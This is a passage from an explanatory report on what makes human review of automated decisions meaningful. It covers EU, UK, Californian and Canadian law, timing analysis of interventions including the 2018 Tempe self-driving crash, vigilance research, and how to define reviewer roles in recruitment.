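In guidelines finalised in 2018, the European data protection authorities rejected a literal reading of "solely" in Article 22, which would let an organisation avoid the article with a single human click. The guidelines require human involvement to be more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Under the guidelines, an organisation also cannot avoid the article by fabricating involvement, for example by having an employee routinely apply automatically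 generated profiles without any real influence on the result.

As Baum and Laux note, many readers understand Article 22 as requiring a human in the loop. The authorities' test is stricter, because a clerk who clicks "confirm" is in the loop but would fail it.

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, acknowledged in its consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) that nobody had yet fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful. It quoted researchers at the Brussels Privacy Hub, who had found the few existing court decisions of little help.

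### When the score is the decision

The model and the person may also belong to different organisations. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies lenders with scores for how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused an applicant, who then asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA described its method in outline but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

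On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. The agency would owe no explanation because it had not decided anything, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

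Under the ruling, Article 22 can still apply to the earlier steps of a process when a human makes the final decision. A Dutch government paper in the records of the Dutch parliament (Staten-Generaal) summarises the judgment as meaning that a decision is automated if the outcome depends mainly on the score, even if a human makes the final decision.

The Court did not give a figure for "strongly", and one would be hard to set. If a lender's staff refuse 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, they may be copying the score, or they may have studied every file and found the score right 98 times. Finding out which would require looking at how the staff reach their decisions, for example by having them assess some files without seeing the score, as the UK's benefits department does with its fraud flags.

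### A proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI that postponed Article 14. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, the proposal would have moved Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. It also specified that the exception for contracts would apply even if a human could have made the decision.

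EU governments appear to have resisted the change to Article 22. The Council of the EU, which represents them, was due to discuss a new draft, its *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), on 27 February 2026. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that the change no longer appears in a draft of the first compromise. A compromise draft has no legal force, so the original wording stays in force unless the Council and the European Parliament agree on a different one.

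### The Dutch guidance and the Uber fine

The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), published the final version of its guidance in July 2025. In its announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the AP confirms that a decision with meaningful human intervention falls outside Article 22. It also warns that how an organisation sets up the intervention is critical, because time pressure or an unclear system can affect the result.

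The guidance consists of examples and questions about four factors: people, technology and design, process, and governance. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, assessors should understand AI well enough for the job and consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use. The second point matters most for credit, because a model's data may not show that an applicant was in hospital when they missed payments, and a clerk who sees only the model's inputs cannot correct for that. Digital Policy Alert describes these points as requirements, but the AP presents the guidance as practical help, so an organisation that departs from it does not automatically break the law.

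The AP had already applied similar reasoning to government in advice from October 2024 (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). It accepted that public bodies may use algorithms to select cases for closer checking without a specific law authorizing this, provided that a person then meaningfully assesses each case. The official must know how the automated process works and how it shapes the decision. The public body must also investigate the risk of discrimination beforehand and reassess it periodically, because an official who sees only the selected cases cannot tell whether the selection was fair.

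In August 2026 the AP fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking Article 22 and for telling drivers too little about profiling. According to EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covers events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and the AP found that the systems permanently deactivated some drivers with persistently low ratings. In *Automated decisions* (2026), CNIL, the French authority that worked with the AP on the case, cites the "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

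Uber has appealed. It maintains that it never automated permanent deactivations, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. The dispute is therefore partly about whether a human took part at all. The courts could uphold the fine without deciding how much a reviewer must do, which is the harder question for a company that employs reviewers.

### The UK puts the test into the statute

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaces Article 22 of that version with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

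Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. An organisation may now automate most significant decisions as long as it informs people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

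The reform reduces the incentive to pretend that a human decided. An EU lender may not automate a refusal unless an exception applies, while a UK lender usually may if it provides the safeguards. But the safeguards still cost money, and a lender avoids them by claiming that a human was involved.

Article 22D also allows a government minister, with Parliament's approval, to make regulations declaring that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. A minister could use this power to close loopholes, or to declare a weak form of review sufficient. The Act already sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them, so a decision falls outside that category even if an official has the opportunity and never uses it.

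The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, explained how it understands the general test in draft guidance of 31 March 2026. In ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, it lists five things that the human should do or have:

- review the decision at a point where this can actually affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
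- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The human should meet these criteria for every decision about a person, so the ICO does not accept spot checks as a way to avoid the rules. If a lender's staff review one refusal in ten, the other nine are still solely automated. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement either. The human has to review the decision before the organisation applies it, and the organisation should record what the human did.

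In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and a personnel manager reviews the attendance data before issuing a warning. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement. This case is easy because a manager can quickly understand a list of arrival times. The ICO recognises that profiling is harder, because reviewers may struggle to explain or challenge a result a model derived from many pieces of data.

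The ICO also separates human involvement from human intervention. Involvement happens while the organisation is making the decision and helps determine whether the rules apply. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* describes intervention as a safeguard after an automated decision, when the person asks for a human to look at it again. A lender with an excellent appeals team still makes automated decisions if nobody reviews refusals before it issues them.

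There is some evidence that organisations claim the exemption without meeting its conditions. According to Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon* (2026), the ICO found that many organisations using automated recruitment tools said they had human review, but the review was often superficial or inconsistent. Applicants did not know that a machine had in effect rejected them. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. These findings show that an organisation's claim to have human review is a poor guide to what its reviewers do. They cannot show that the exemption caused the poor reviews, since organisations also run poor reviews where they gain no legal benefit.

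The ICO took comments on the draft until 29 May 2026. In mid-November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice on the subject. The guidance is not binding, but courts will have to take the finished code into account in relevant cases, as Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) points out.

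### California's three elements

California regulates "automated decisionmaking technology" under its consumer privacy law. The state privacy agency's board approved the rules on 24 July 2025, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope* (2025), and they took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part of the rules that covers it.

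The rules apply to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Faegre Drinker (2025) quote the definition of that involvement, which requires the reviewer to know how to interpret and use the output, to review and analyse it along with any other information relevant to the decision, and to have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

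This is the most concrete of the legal definitions, and its second element is the most demanding. A reviewer who has the authority to change a result but never analyses it does not meet the definition. However, the rules do not specify how long the analysis should take or how good it must be, so a business could give a reviewer a complete file and thirty seconds to read it, then argue that the reviewer analysed it.

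An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, meaning that its output is a key factor in the decision. This is close to the reasoning in SCHUFA. After broad criticism, the agency dropped this provision and narrowed the definition in May 2025. As a result, a business whose reviewers meet the three elements stays outside the rules even if the reviewers follow the score almost every time.

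A business covered by the rules must tell consumers beforehand that it uses the technology, explain on request how it did so, and usually let them opt out. It does not have to offer the opt-out if consumers can appeal to a human who has the authority to overturn the decision.

### Canada adds human involvement as the stakes rise

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments but not private companies, is structured differently. It covers both systems that make administrative decisions and systems that help officials make them. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it applies even if there is a human in the loop or an officer makes the final decision. A department therefore can't avoid the directive by adding a nominal reviewer.

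The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publish the results before a system goes into use. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four levels, from little impact to very high impact. At levels 2 to 4, the department must also arrange a peer review, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

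The directive requires more human involvement at higher levels. Before the 2025 amendments, a system at level 1 or 2 could decide without direct human involvement, while at levels 3 and 4 a human had to make the final decision. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, partly to strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials.

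This model lets a department automate minor decisions openly and reserve its staff for important ones. Its weak point is the score, because the department fills in the questionnaire itself. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page instructs departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they do not know an answer. For a question about risk, not knowing the answer could therefore lower the impact level and the human involvement required. At the higher levels, a department can also formally meet the requirement for human involvement by having an officer sign whatever the system recommends, though the directive's other requirements still apply.

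### The tests side by side

Under the laws in the first three rows of the table, the rules on automated decisions still apply if a person's involvement is only nominal. Canada's rules apply whether or not the involvement is nominal.

| Law | What the person must know | What the person may change | What the person must consider | If involvement is nominal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the authorities' guidelines | Enough to be competent to change the decision | The decision | All the relevant data | The decision is prohibited unless an exception applies |
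| UK Articles 22A–22D, with the ICO's draft guidance | The system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | The decision, before it takes effect | The relevant data and factors behind the decision | The organisation owes the four safeguards, and stricter conditions apply to sensitive data |
| California's regulations | How to interpret and use the output | The decision, based on their own analysis | The output and any other relevant information | The business owes notice, access and an opt-out or appeal |
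| Canada's directive | Enough to review and explain the system's decisions | The final decision, at high impact levels | Whatever the law behind the decision requires | The directive applies anyway, and at high levels the department may be in breach |

The first three tests are worded similarly, but failing them has different consequences. A sham review can make a decision unlawful in the EU, while in the UK or California the organisation may have been free to automate the decision openly. None of the tests sets a minimum time per case or a minimum hit rate.

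The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) comes closest to measuring performance, in its advice for EU institutions, which have their own version of Article 22. Its *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (2026) includes indicators such as the error detection rate and how often reviewers override the system. The EDPS also tells institutions to re-evaluate their oversight whenever they update the system, because earlier training may no longer fit.

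### One refusal, confirmed by a clerk

Suppose a bank's model gives a loan applicant a score of 540, and the bank's cut-off is 600. A clerk sees the applicant's name, the score and a button marked "confirm refusal". The clerk is allowed to send applications to a manager instead but has never done so, because nothing on the screen would justify it.

In the EU, the clerk has not considered the relevant data and so fails the authorities' test. The refusal is therefore solely automated, and the bank needs an exception. It could argue that automation is necessary for the contract, but the authorities interpret "necessary" narrowly. A bank that already pays someone to handle each refusal will also have trouble showing that a human decision is impractical. The Commission's proposal would have removed this difficulty. If the score comes from an outside agency, the agency also falls under Article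 22, because the bank draws strongly on its score.

In the UK, the ICO lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application among decisions with a significant effect. The clerk's click does not change this, so the bank must provide the four safeguards. The refusal can be lawful if the bank does this and uses no sensitive data, but a bank that believed its clerk made the decision has probably not provided the safeguards.

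In California, the clerk fails the second element because they analysed no other information, and also fails the first if nobody has explained what 540 means. But much of the data in loan applications is exempt from the state's privacy law because federal financial law covers it, so the rule is more likely to affect a landlord or an employer who works this way. Canada's directive would not bind a private bank, but if a federal department ran the loan scheme, the directive would apply whether or not the clerk was involved.

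The bank can make the clerk a real decision-maker, but it would have to show them the applicant's income, debts and explanation of any missed payments, teach them how the model goes wrong, and let them approve the loan. If the model proposes 600 refusals a month and each file takes twenty minutes, the reviews take 200 hours a month.

The bank could also admit that the model decides. In the UK, it could then tell applicants this and assign its best staff to appeals. If 30 of the 600 refused applicants appeal, reviewing their files takes ten hours. The other 570 get no human review, but they know that a model refused them and that they can ask for a person to review the decision.

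## Choosing the points at which a person can still change the outcome

Most of these laws expect a reviewer to be able to change the outcome, but they leave each organisation to work out when that is possible. A reviewer with full authority and a complete file can't help if the harm has already happened by the time they open it. An organisation can check for this before the system goes into use, in five steps:

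1. List the ways the system can cause harm, and keep different harms apart. A benefits system might stop payments to an eligible family, pay someone who is not eligible, or treat one group worse across thousands of cases.
2. For each harm, find the last moment at which a person could prevent it and, if it is reversible, the last moment at which a person could undo it.
3. Find the first moment at which a sign of the problem reaches the reviewer. A warning in a log file that nobody reads does not count.
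4. Estimate how long the reviewer needs to notice the sign, understand it, decide what to do and do it.
5. Compare the time needed with the time available.

A person can intervene in time only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act ≤ last useful moment − first sign

The last moment when a person can prevent a harm usually comes before the harm itself, because an intervention takes time to work. A car needs some distance to stop, for example, and a payment system may need a day to process a change. Even a reviewer who has enough time may miss the warning sign or misjudge it.

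The estimate in step 4 should cover slow reviewers as well as average ones. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) analysed 129 studies of how quickly drivers take over from an automated car. Where the average time was longer, the times also varied more, so a design based on the average would leave many drivers too little time. Drivers took over faster when a sound or vibration alerted them than when they got only a visual signal or none. They took over more slowly when they were holding a device or doing another visual task.

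### A benefit payment

Suppose a benefits system flags a family on 1 June because its income seems too high, and schedules a stop on the payment due on 15 June. The payment file closes on 13 June, so an official has twelve days to lift the stop. The official opens the case after two days, waits seven days for the family to send a payslip, decides in twenty minutes, and needs a day to get the change into the payment system. The whole process takes about ten days, so the family gets its money on time.

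If the family takes fourteen days to send the payslip, the total is seventeen days and the review comes too late. Asking the official to read faster would not help, because nearly all of this time is spent waiting. But the office can move the deadline for the review to 13 July if it keeps paying until the official has decided. It may then have to recover one payment.

Different harms from the same decision can have different deadlines. The office can still refund the missing money in August, but it has to act before the June payment to prevent an eviction or a week without enough food, because it cannot undo either one. In HMRC's Child Benefit rollout, the payroll check came too late to prevent this kind of harm.

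### The Tempe crash in seconds

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

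| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Had not yet detected the pedestrian | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian about 350 feet ahead and classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down, with no signal from the car |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and predicted each time that the object would stay out of the car's path | Still looking down, with no signal |
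| 1.5 | Planned to steer around an unknown object partly in its lane | Still looking down, with no signal |
| 1.2 | Determined that a collision was imminent, and held back braking for one second | Looked up about 1 second before impact, with no signal |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and started a gradual slowdown | Had her first signal from the car |
| 0.02 | Disengaged when the operator took the wheel | Began to steer, at 39 mph |

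The software never identified the woman as a pedestrian. It was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore could not detect that she was walking steadily into the car's path.

An attentive driver would probably have seen the pedestrian as the car came out of a curve, 3.9 seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that the driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds. Suppose such a driver takes 0.6 seconds to notice her, 0.4 to understand that she is crossing, 0.2 to decide, and 0.3 to press a pedal their foot is already hovering over. That makes 1.5 seconds, so the arrangement passes the test with 0.4 seconds to spare.

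The 1.9 seconds is a conservative estimate. It appears to have been calculated by subtracting the full 2.1 seconds of braking time, although a braking car covers less ground than one at constant speed. The car was 243 feet away and needed about 70 feet to stop, which gives the driver roughly 2.6 seconds. Even then, looking at a screen for little more than a second would use up the margin.

The result is different if the operator's first sign is the car's alarm. Nobody can notice, understand, decide and act in the 0.2 seconds it left. An alarm one second earlier, when the software first recognised the emergency, would hardly have helped, because stopping would have taken nearly all of the remaining distance. The car had data about the pedestrian for more than five seconds, but none of it reached the operator in time to be useful, so she could have acted only on what she saw through the windscreen.

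### The safeguards that Uber had assumed

Uber designed the car to delay braking for one second because it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. During that second, the operator was supposed to recognise the danger without any alert. If the software then calculated that its maximum permitted braking could not prevent the crash, it did not brake hard even to make the impact less severe.

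The Volvo also came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. In simulations that Volvo ran for the NTSB, the factory braking avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But a British test centre, Thatcham Research, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a crash dummy, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

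Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then removed the second person and gave the driver a tablet for notes, which allowed it to run more cars. The driver now had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and had no colleague in the car to spot a hazard or notice if the driver was using a phone.

Uber had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the recordings they checked showed 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, of whom Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. These violations should have shown the company that its ban was not enough. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator in the Tempe crash, who was streaming a television show on her phone. On that trip, she spent 34%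 of the time the car was moving looking down towards the phone.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. Uber had specified the operator's duties and given her at least three weeks of training, which included practice with jaywalking pedestrians. But it assumed that she would be watching the road, and with the other safeguards gone or weakened, safety depended almost entirely on her doing so.

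### Why it is hard to wait for a rare failure

The difficulty of the job itself probably contributed to the crash, even if the employee was careless. Bainbridge (1983) had explained this difficulty decades earlier in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers in these fields automate what they can and leave people with the rest, which is usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

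Skills fade without practice, so an operator who has spent months watching may have become a beginner again, yet has to take over when something is wrong and the task needs more skill than usual. Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge notes that people who control a plant manually may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for its current state, whereas someone who must react within seconds has little information to go on.

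Bainbridge argued, citing earlier experiments, that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect rare faults, but then someone needs to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge also advised against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, since they would stop trusting it. One irony Bainbridge identified is that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

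The half-hour figure goes back to experiments by Norman Mackworth in the 1940s. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed. Mackworth found that people detected fewer signals as the task went on, with a robust decline after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging them to pay attention had no effect, so a notice telling staff to stay alert probably won't help. In a 1958 experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes also reduced the decline markedly. Bainbridge was therefore too pessimistic in calling this kind of monitoring humanly impossible, since well-planned breaks and feedback can help.

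People are also more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In a 1969 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, participants looked for a slightly larger disk in a row of six. The larger disk appeared in between 2% and 36% of the displays, and participants detected a smaller share of the larger disks when they were rare. Similarly, when an AI system makes few errors, a reviewer may be more likely to miss any given error.

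Researchers still disagree about why people detect fewer signals the longer they watch for them. Observers may become less able to tell a signal from background noise, they may want more evidence before they report one, or their attention may lapse completely for short periods. The best remedy depends on the cause. A clearer display could help with the first problem, managers who tolerate false alarms might help with the second, and more breaks might help with the third. Many studies cannot separate these causes because they rely too much on hit rates and reaction times, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*.

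Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline in vigilance one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but conclude that no single theory explains it. In recent experiments they describe, greater motivation and interest reduced mind wandering and slowed the decline. This suggests that people do not simply run out of attention, and that the design of the job can affect how quickly their vigilance declines.

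In cars, attention can start to drop well before half an hour. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* measured drivers' brain activity and found one drop in attention early in the drive, when the task seemed undemanding, and another after prolonged driving. McWilliams and Ward also warn in *Underload on the Road* (2021) that monotony and having too little to do can weaken drivers' responses to danger.

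None of this research fully explains the Tempe crash, because the operator's attention did not fade during the trip. Her show was already playing before the car reached the public road. The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and may have learned that she seldom had to intervene. Breaks alone would not correct this. After the crash, Uber brought back the second person and installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. It also required a break after two hours, which is still a long time to watch for rare failures.

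### Choosing the type of intervention

The table lists four types of intervention. The last three correspond to categories in the draft European standard, for which DIN has published the contents list.

| Intervention | When it is suitable | Logs | Alerts | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review before effect | The output can wait for the reviewer | What the system proposed and what the reviewer decided | A reminder before a waiting case reaches its deadline | Matters least, because the output has not taken effect |
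| Intervention on an alert | The system must act by itself, and a warning can come early enough | Every alert, and every failure that set off no alert | Early, hard to miss and tested on known failures | A correction or stop that works in the time left |
| Continuous monitoring | A person can recognise a problem that no detector catches, and can still act after seeing it | A live view of the system, and records of whether reviewers are watching | Useful as support, but the reviewer cannot depend on them | A stop control that works immediately |
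| Later review with reversal | Someone can undo the harm, or the problem shows only across many cases | Complete records of inputs, outputs and the people affected | Signs of a trend, such as a rise in complaints | Essential, with a known deadline |

A designer can start by asking whether the output can wait for review. The benefits office can hold a decision to stop payments, but a car cannot wait for someone to approve its braking. Waiting can also cause harm, for example if a family with no income waits three weeks for its first payment. In that case it may be better to pay at once and recover the money if the claim turns out to be wrong.

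If the output cannot wait, an alert is usually better than asking someone to watch constantly. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) argues that users should not have to monitor an AI system in detail or intervene routinely. It also treats review and intervention as inseparable, so the alert must give the person enough information to judge what is wrong.

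But an alert depends on the accuracy of whatever triggers it. The software in Tempe misjudged the pedestrian's path until the last moments, so an alert that relied on its judgement was bound to come late. A separate detector may catch what the main system misses. In Volvo's simulations, the factory warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. By the same distance calculation as before, that leaves a driver about 1.3 seconds to start braking, slightly less than the 1.5 seconds assumed above, but braking even a little late would have made the impact much less severe.

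Continuous monitoring makes sense where a person can recognise a danger that no available detector can, as with test cars on public roads. The organisation then has to plan for breaks, feedback and checks on whether people are watching.

Most systems need people to be able to intervene at more than one point. A benefits office might review each decision to stop payments before it takes effect, have the system alert officials to contradictory income records, and examine a month's decisions together to see whether one group is losing payments more often than others. An organisation that uses AI agents has to choose these points for each kind of action the agents can take.

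### When nobody can act in time

If no type of intervention can stop a harm in time, adding a reviewer will not help. The organisation then has to change the system or use it differently.

One option is an automatic safeguard. Bainbridge argued that when a process can fail within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response, whatever that costs. For a car this means automatic emergency braking, and for a benefits system it might be a fixed limit on how much the software can deduct from a payment without an official's approval. After the crash, Uber worked with Volvo to keep the factory braking switched on. It also stopped delaying its own software's braking and let the software brake hard even when a collision was unavoidable.

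The system can also fall back to a safe default state when something goes wrong or nobody responds. Arizona's rules for driverless cars call this a "minimal risk condition" and give a complete stop as an example. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, but notes that an aircraft in the air cannot just stop. The safe state can differ between decisions within one system. When the benefits office is deciding whether to end a payment, the safe default is usually to keep paying, because an overpayment is easier to correct than an eviction.

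Restricting where and how a system is used can give people more time to intervene. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it limited its cars to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. At that speed, a driver who sees a pedestrian 243 feet away has about 6 seconds to start braking, compared with about 2.6 seconds at the speed of the Tempe car. An organisation that uses AI for decisions can similarly limit it to cases where a mistake is easy to reverse.

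If none of these measures reduces the risk enough, the remaining option is not to use the system. Bainbridge applied this to industrial plants that can fail within seconds, arguing that nobody should build such a plant if a reliable automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

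## Defining the reviewer's task and qualifications

Once an organisation has chosen the point where a person can intervene, it has to decide what that person should do and who is able to do it. An instruction such as "review the output" is too vague. A recruiter given this instruction and a ranked list of 3,000 applicants could check that the list looks plausible, read the top ten applications, or read all of them, and in each case could truthfully report having reviewed the output. But a recruiter who read only the top ten would miss a strong candidate whom the tool ranked 800th.

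### A role description for a recruiter

A usable description of the reviewer's task covers the errors to look for, the standard to judge by, the evidence to consult, the grounds for intervening, the record to keep, and the person to contact when the reviewer cannot settle a case.

To list the errors, the organisation has to know roughly how the tool works. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) breaks CV screening into stages. The software first parses each CV, extracting facts such as job titles and dates. It then converts the text into numbers, scores each applicant by how closely their CV matches the job description, and ranks the applicants to produce a shortlist. In some tools, a large language model does the scoring directly.

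Parsing is error-prone because people lay out and phrase their CVs differently. For example, the software might miss a job listed in a side column. Tools that mainly count shared keywords can also overlook experience described in other words. On the recruiter's screen, both mistakes look the same as a deserved low score.

Suppose the city council from the earlier examples holds back all rejections until a recruiter has checked a selection of them. Its role description might look like this:

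| Part of the description | Instruction to the recruiter |
|---|---|
| Errors to look for | Facts that the tool missed or misread. Relevant experience in unusual wording. Low ranks that seem to result from a career break or a foreign degree. |
| Standard of judgment | The essential criteria in the job advertisement. Disregard age, gender, nationality, career breaks and the country where the applicant studied. |
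| Evidence to consult | The original CV and cover letter, not the tool's summary. Read every application that the tool marks for a gap in employment, and a random 100 of the other proposed rejections. |
| Grounds for intervening | Move an applicant onto the shortlist if they meet the criteria at least as well as the weakest person on it. Stop using the ranking for this vacancy if you find the same error three times. |
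| Record to keep | The tool's rank, your decision and the criterion that decided it, for every application you read, including those where you agree with the tool. |
| Whom to contact | The recruitment lead about a single application you cannot settle, the technician about a repeated error, and the equality officer about possible unfairness to a group. Hold the rejections until they reply. |

The limit of three errors is arbitrary, and each council would have to choose its own. But a recruiter with a set limit knows when to stop, and a manager will find it harder to call the decision to stop an overreaction.

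### Why one recruiter cannot see a pattern

Under the description, the reviewer refers suspicions of unfairness to someone else, because a person who reads applications one at a time can't easily confirm them. Suppose the tool shortlists 20% of applicants with domestic degrees but only 12% of equally qualified applicants with foreign degrees. A recruiter who reads 40 applications in a day might see ten from people with foreign degrees. On average, a fair tool would shortlist two of those ten, and this one would shortlist 1.2. The recruiter wouldn't notice the difference, because even a fair tool would shortlist one or none of the ten on more than a third of such days.

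If 750 of the council's 3,000 applicants have foreign degrees, the tool will shortlist about 90 of them instead of 150. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large. But to find it, someone has to count the results for each group and check that the groups are similarly qualified.

The framework by Gaube and colleagues separates the task layer, where people and software do the job itself, from the oversight layer, where people monitor that work and intervene. It further divides oversight into real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of many outputs together, and compliance oversight, which concerns laws and contracts. In the earlier example, these are the jobs of the radiologist, the designer and the compliance officer, respectively.

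They also provide a template for documenting all this. The user first describes the task, the AI system, the people who work with it and the organisation around them. The user then records the purpose, supporting technology, staff and organisation of each relevant layer of oversight, and explains how its staff will monitor the system, assess risks, decide and intervene.

Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Their hiring example is software that transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower an applicant's score.

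| Layer | Who does it | What they monitor | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hiring manager | Sound quality and transcription errors for each applicant | Ignore the score and assess the applicant independently |
| Systemic | Technician | Technical benchmarks, and shifts in scores between groups | Warn the others or stop the scoring |
| Compliance | Compliance officer | Whether the problems that others report are really unfair | Warn the others, stop the scoring and suggest a remedy |

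Writing down the roles and decision thresholds for this case revealed the risk, mentioned earlier, that two overseers would each rely on the other. Gaube and colleagues do not say which two, but the completed template shows how this could happen. The technician and the compliance officer can each stop the scoring, but neither has a rule for when to do so, because all the overseers act on their training, duties and discretion. If scores for non-native speakers fall, the technician may report the drop and wait for a verdict on fairness, while the compliance officer assumes that the technician would have stopped the software if the problem were serious.

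A clearer rule would require the technician to stop the scoring when the gap between groups exceeds a set limit, and allow only the compliance officer to restart it. The template doesn't supply such rules, but it makes their absence easier to notice. Its developers filled in the examples themselves, so the examples cannot show whether using the template improves an organisation's oversight.

### Telling reviewers which norms to apply

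A reviewer may know the job and have the right documents, yet not know which differences between applicants should count. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a relevant experiment, reported by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In the summer of 2023, the Centre asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose whom to hire or lend to.

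The applicants were 528 members of the public who had completed two tasks. In one, they added up numbers for five minutes. In the other, they received a loan, which an investment tripled, and decided how much to pay back. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants, with their gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and picked one from each pair. The human resources staff earned more if the applicant they picked had solved more sums, and the bankers earned more if the applicant they picked had repaid more.

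The researchers divided the professionals into three groups:

- 460 decided without AI.
- 474 received recommendations from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told them that relying on it would ensure they did not discriminate.
- 477 received recommendations from a "generic" AI, which strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

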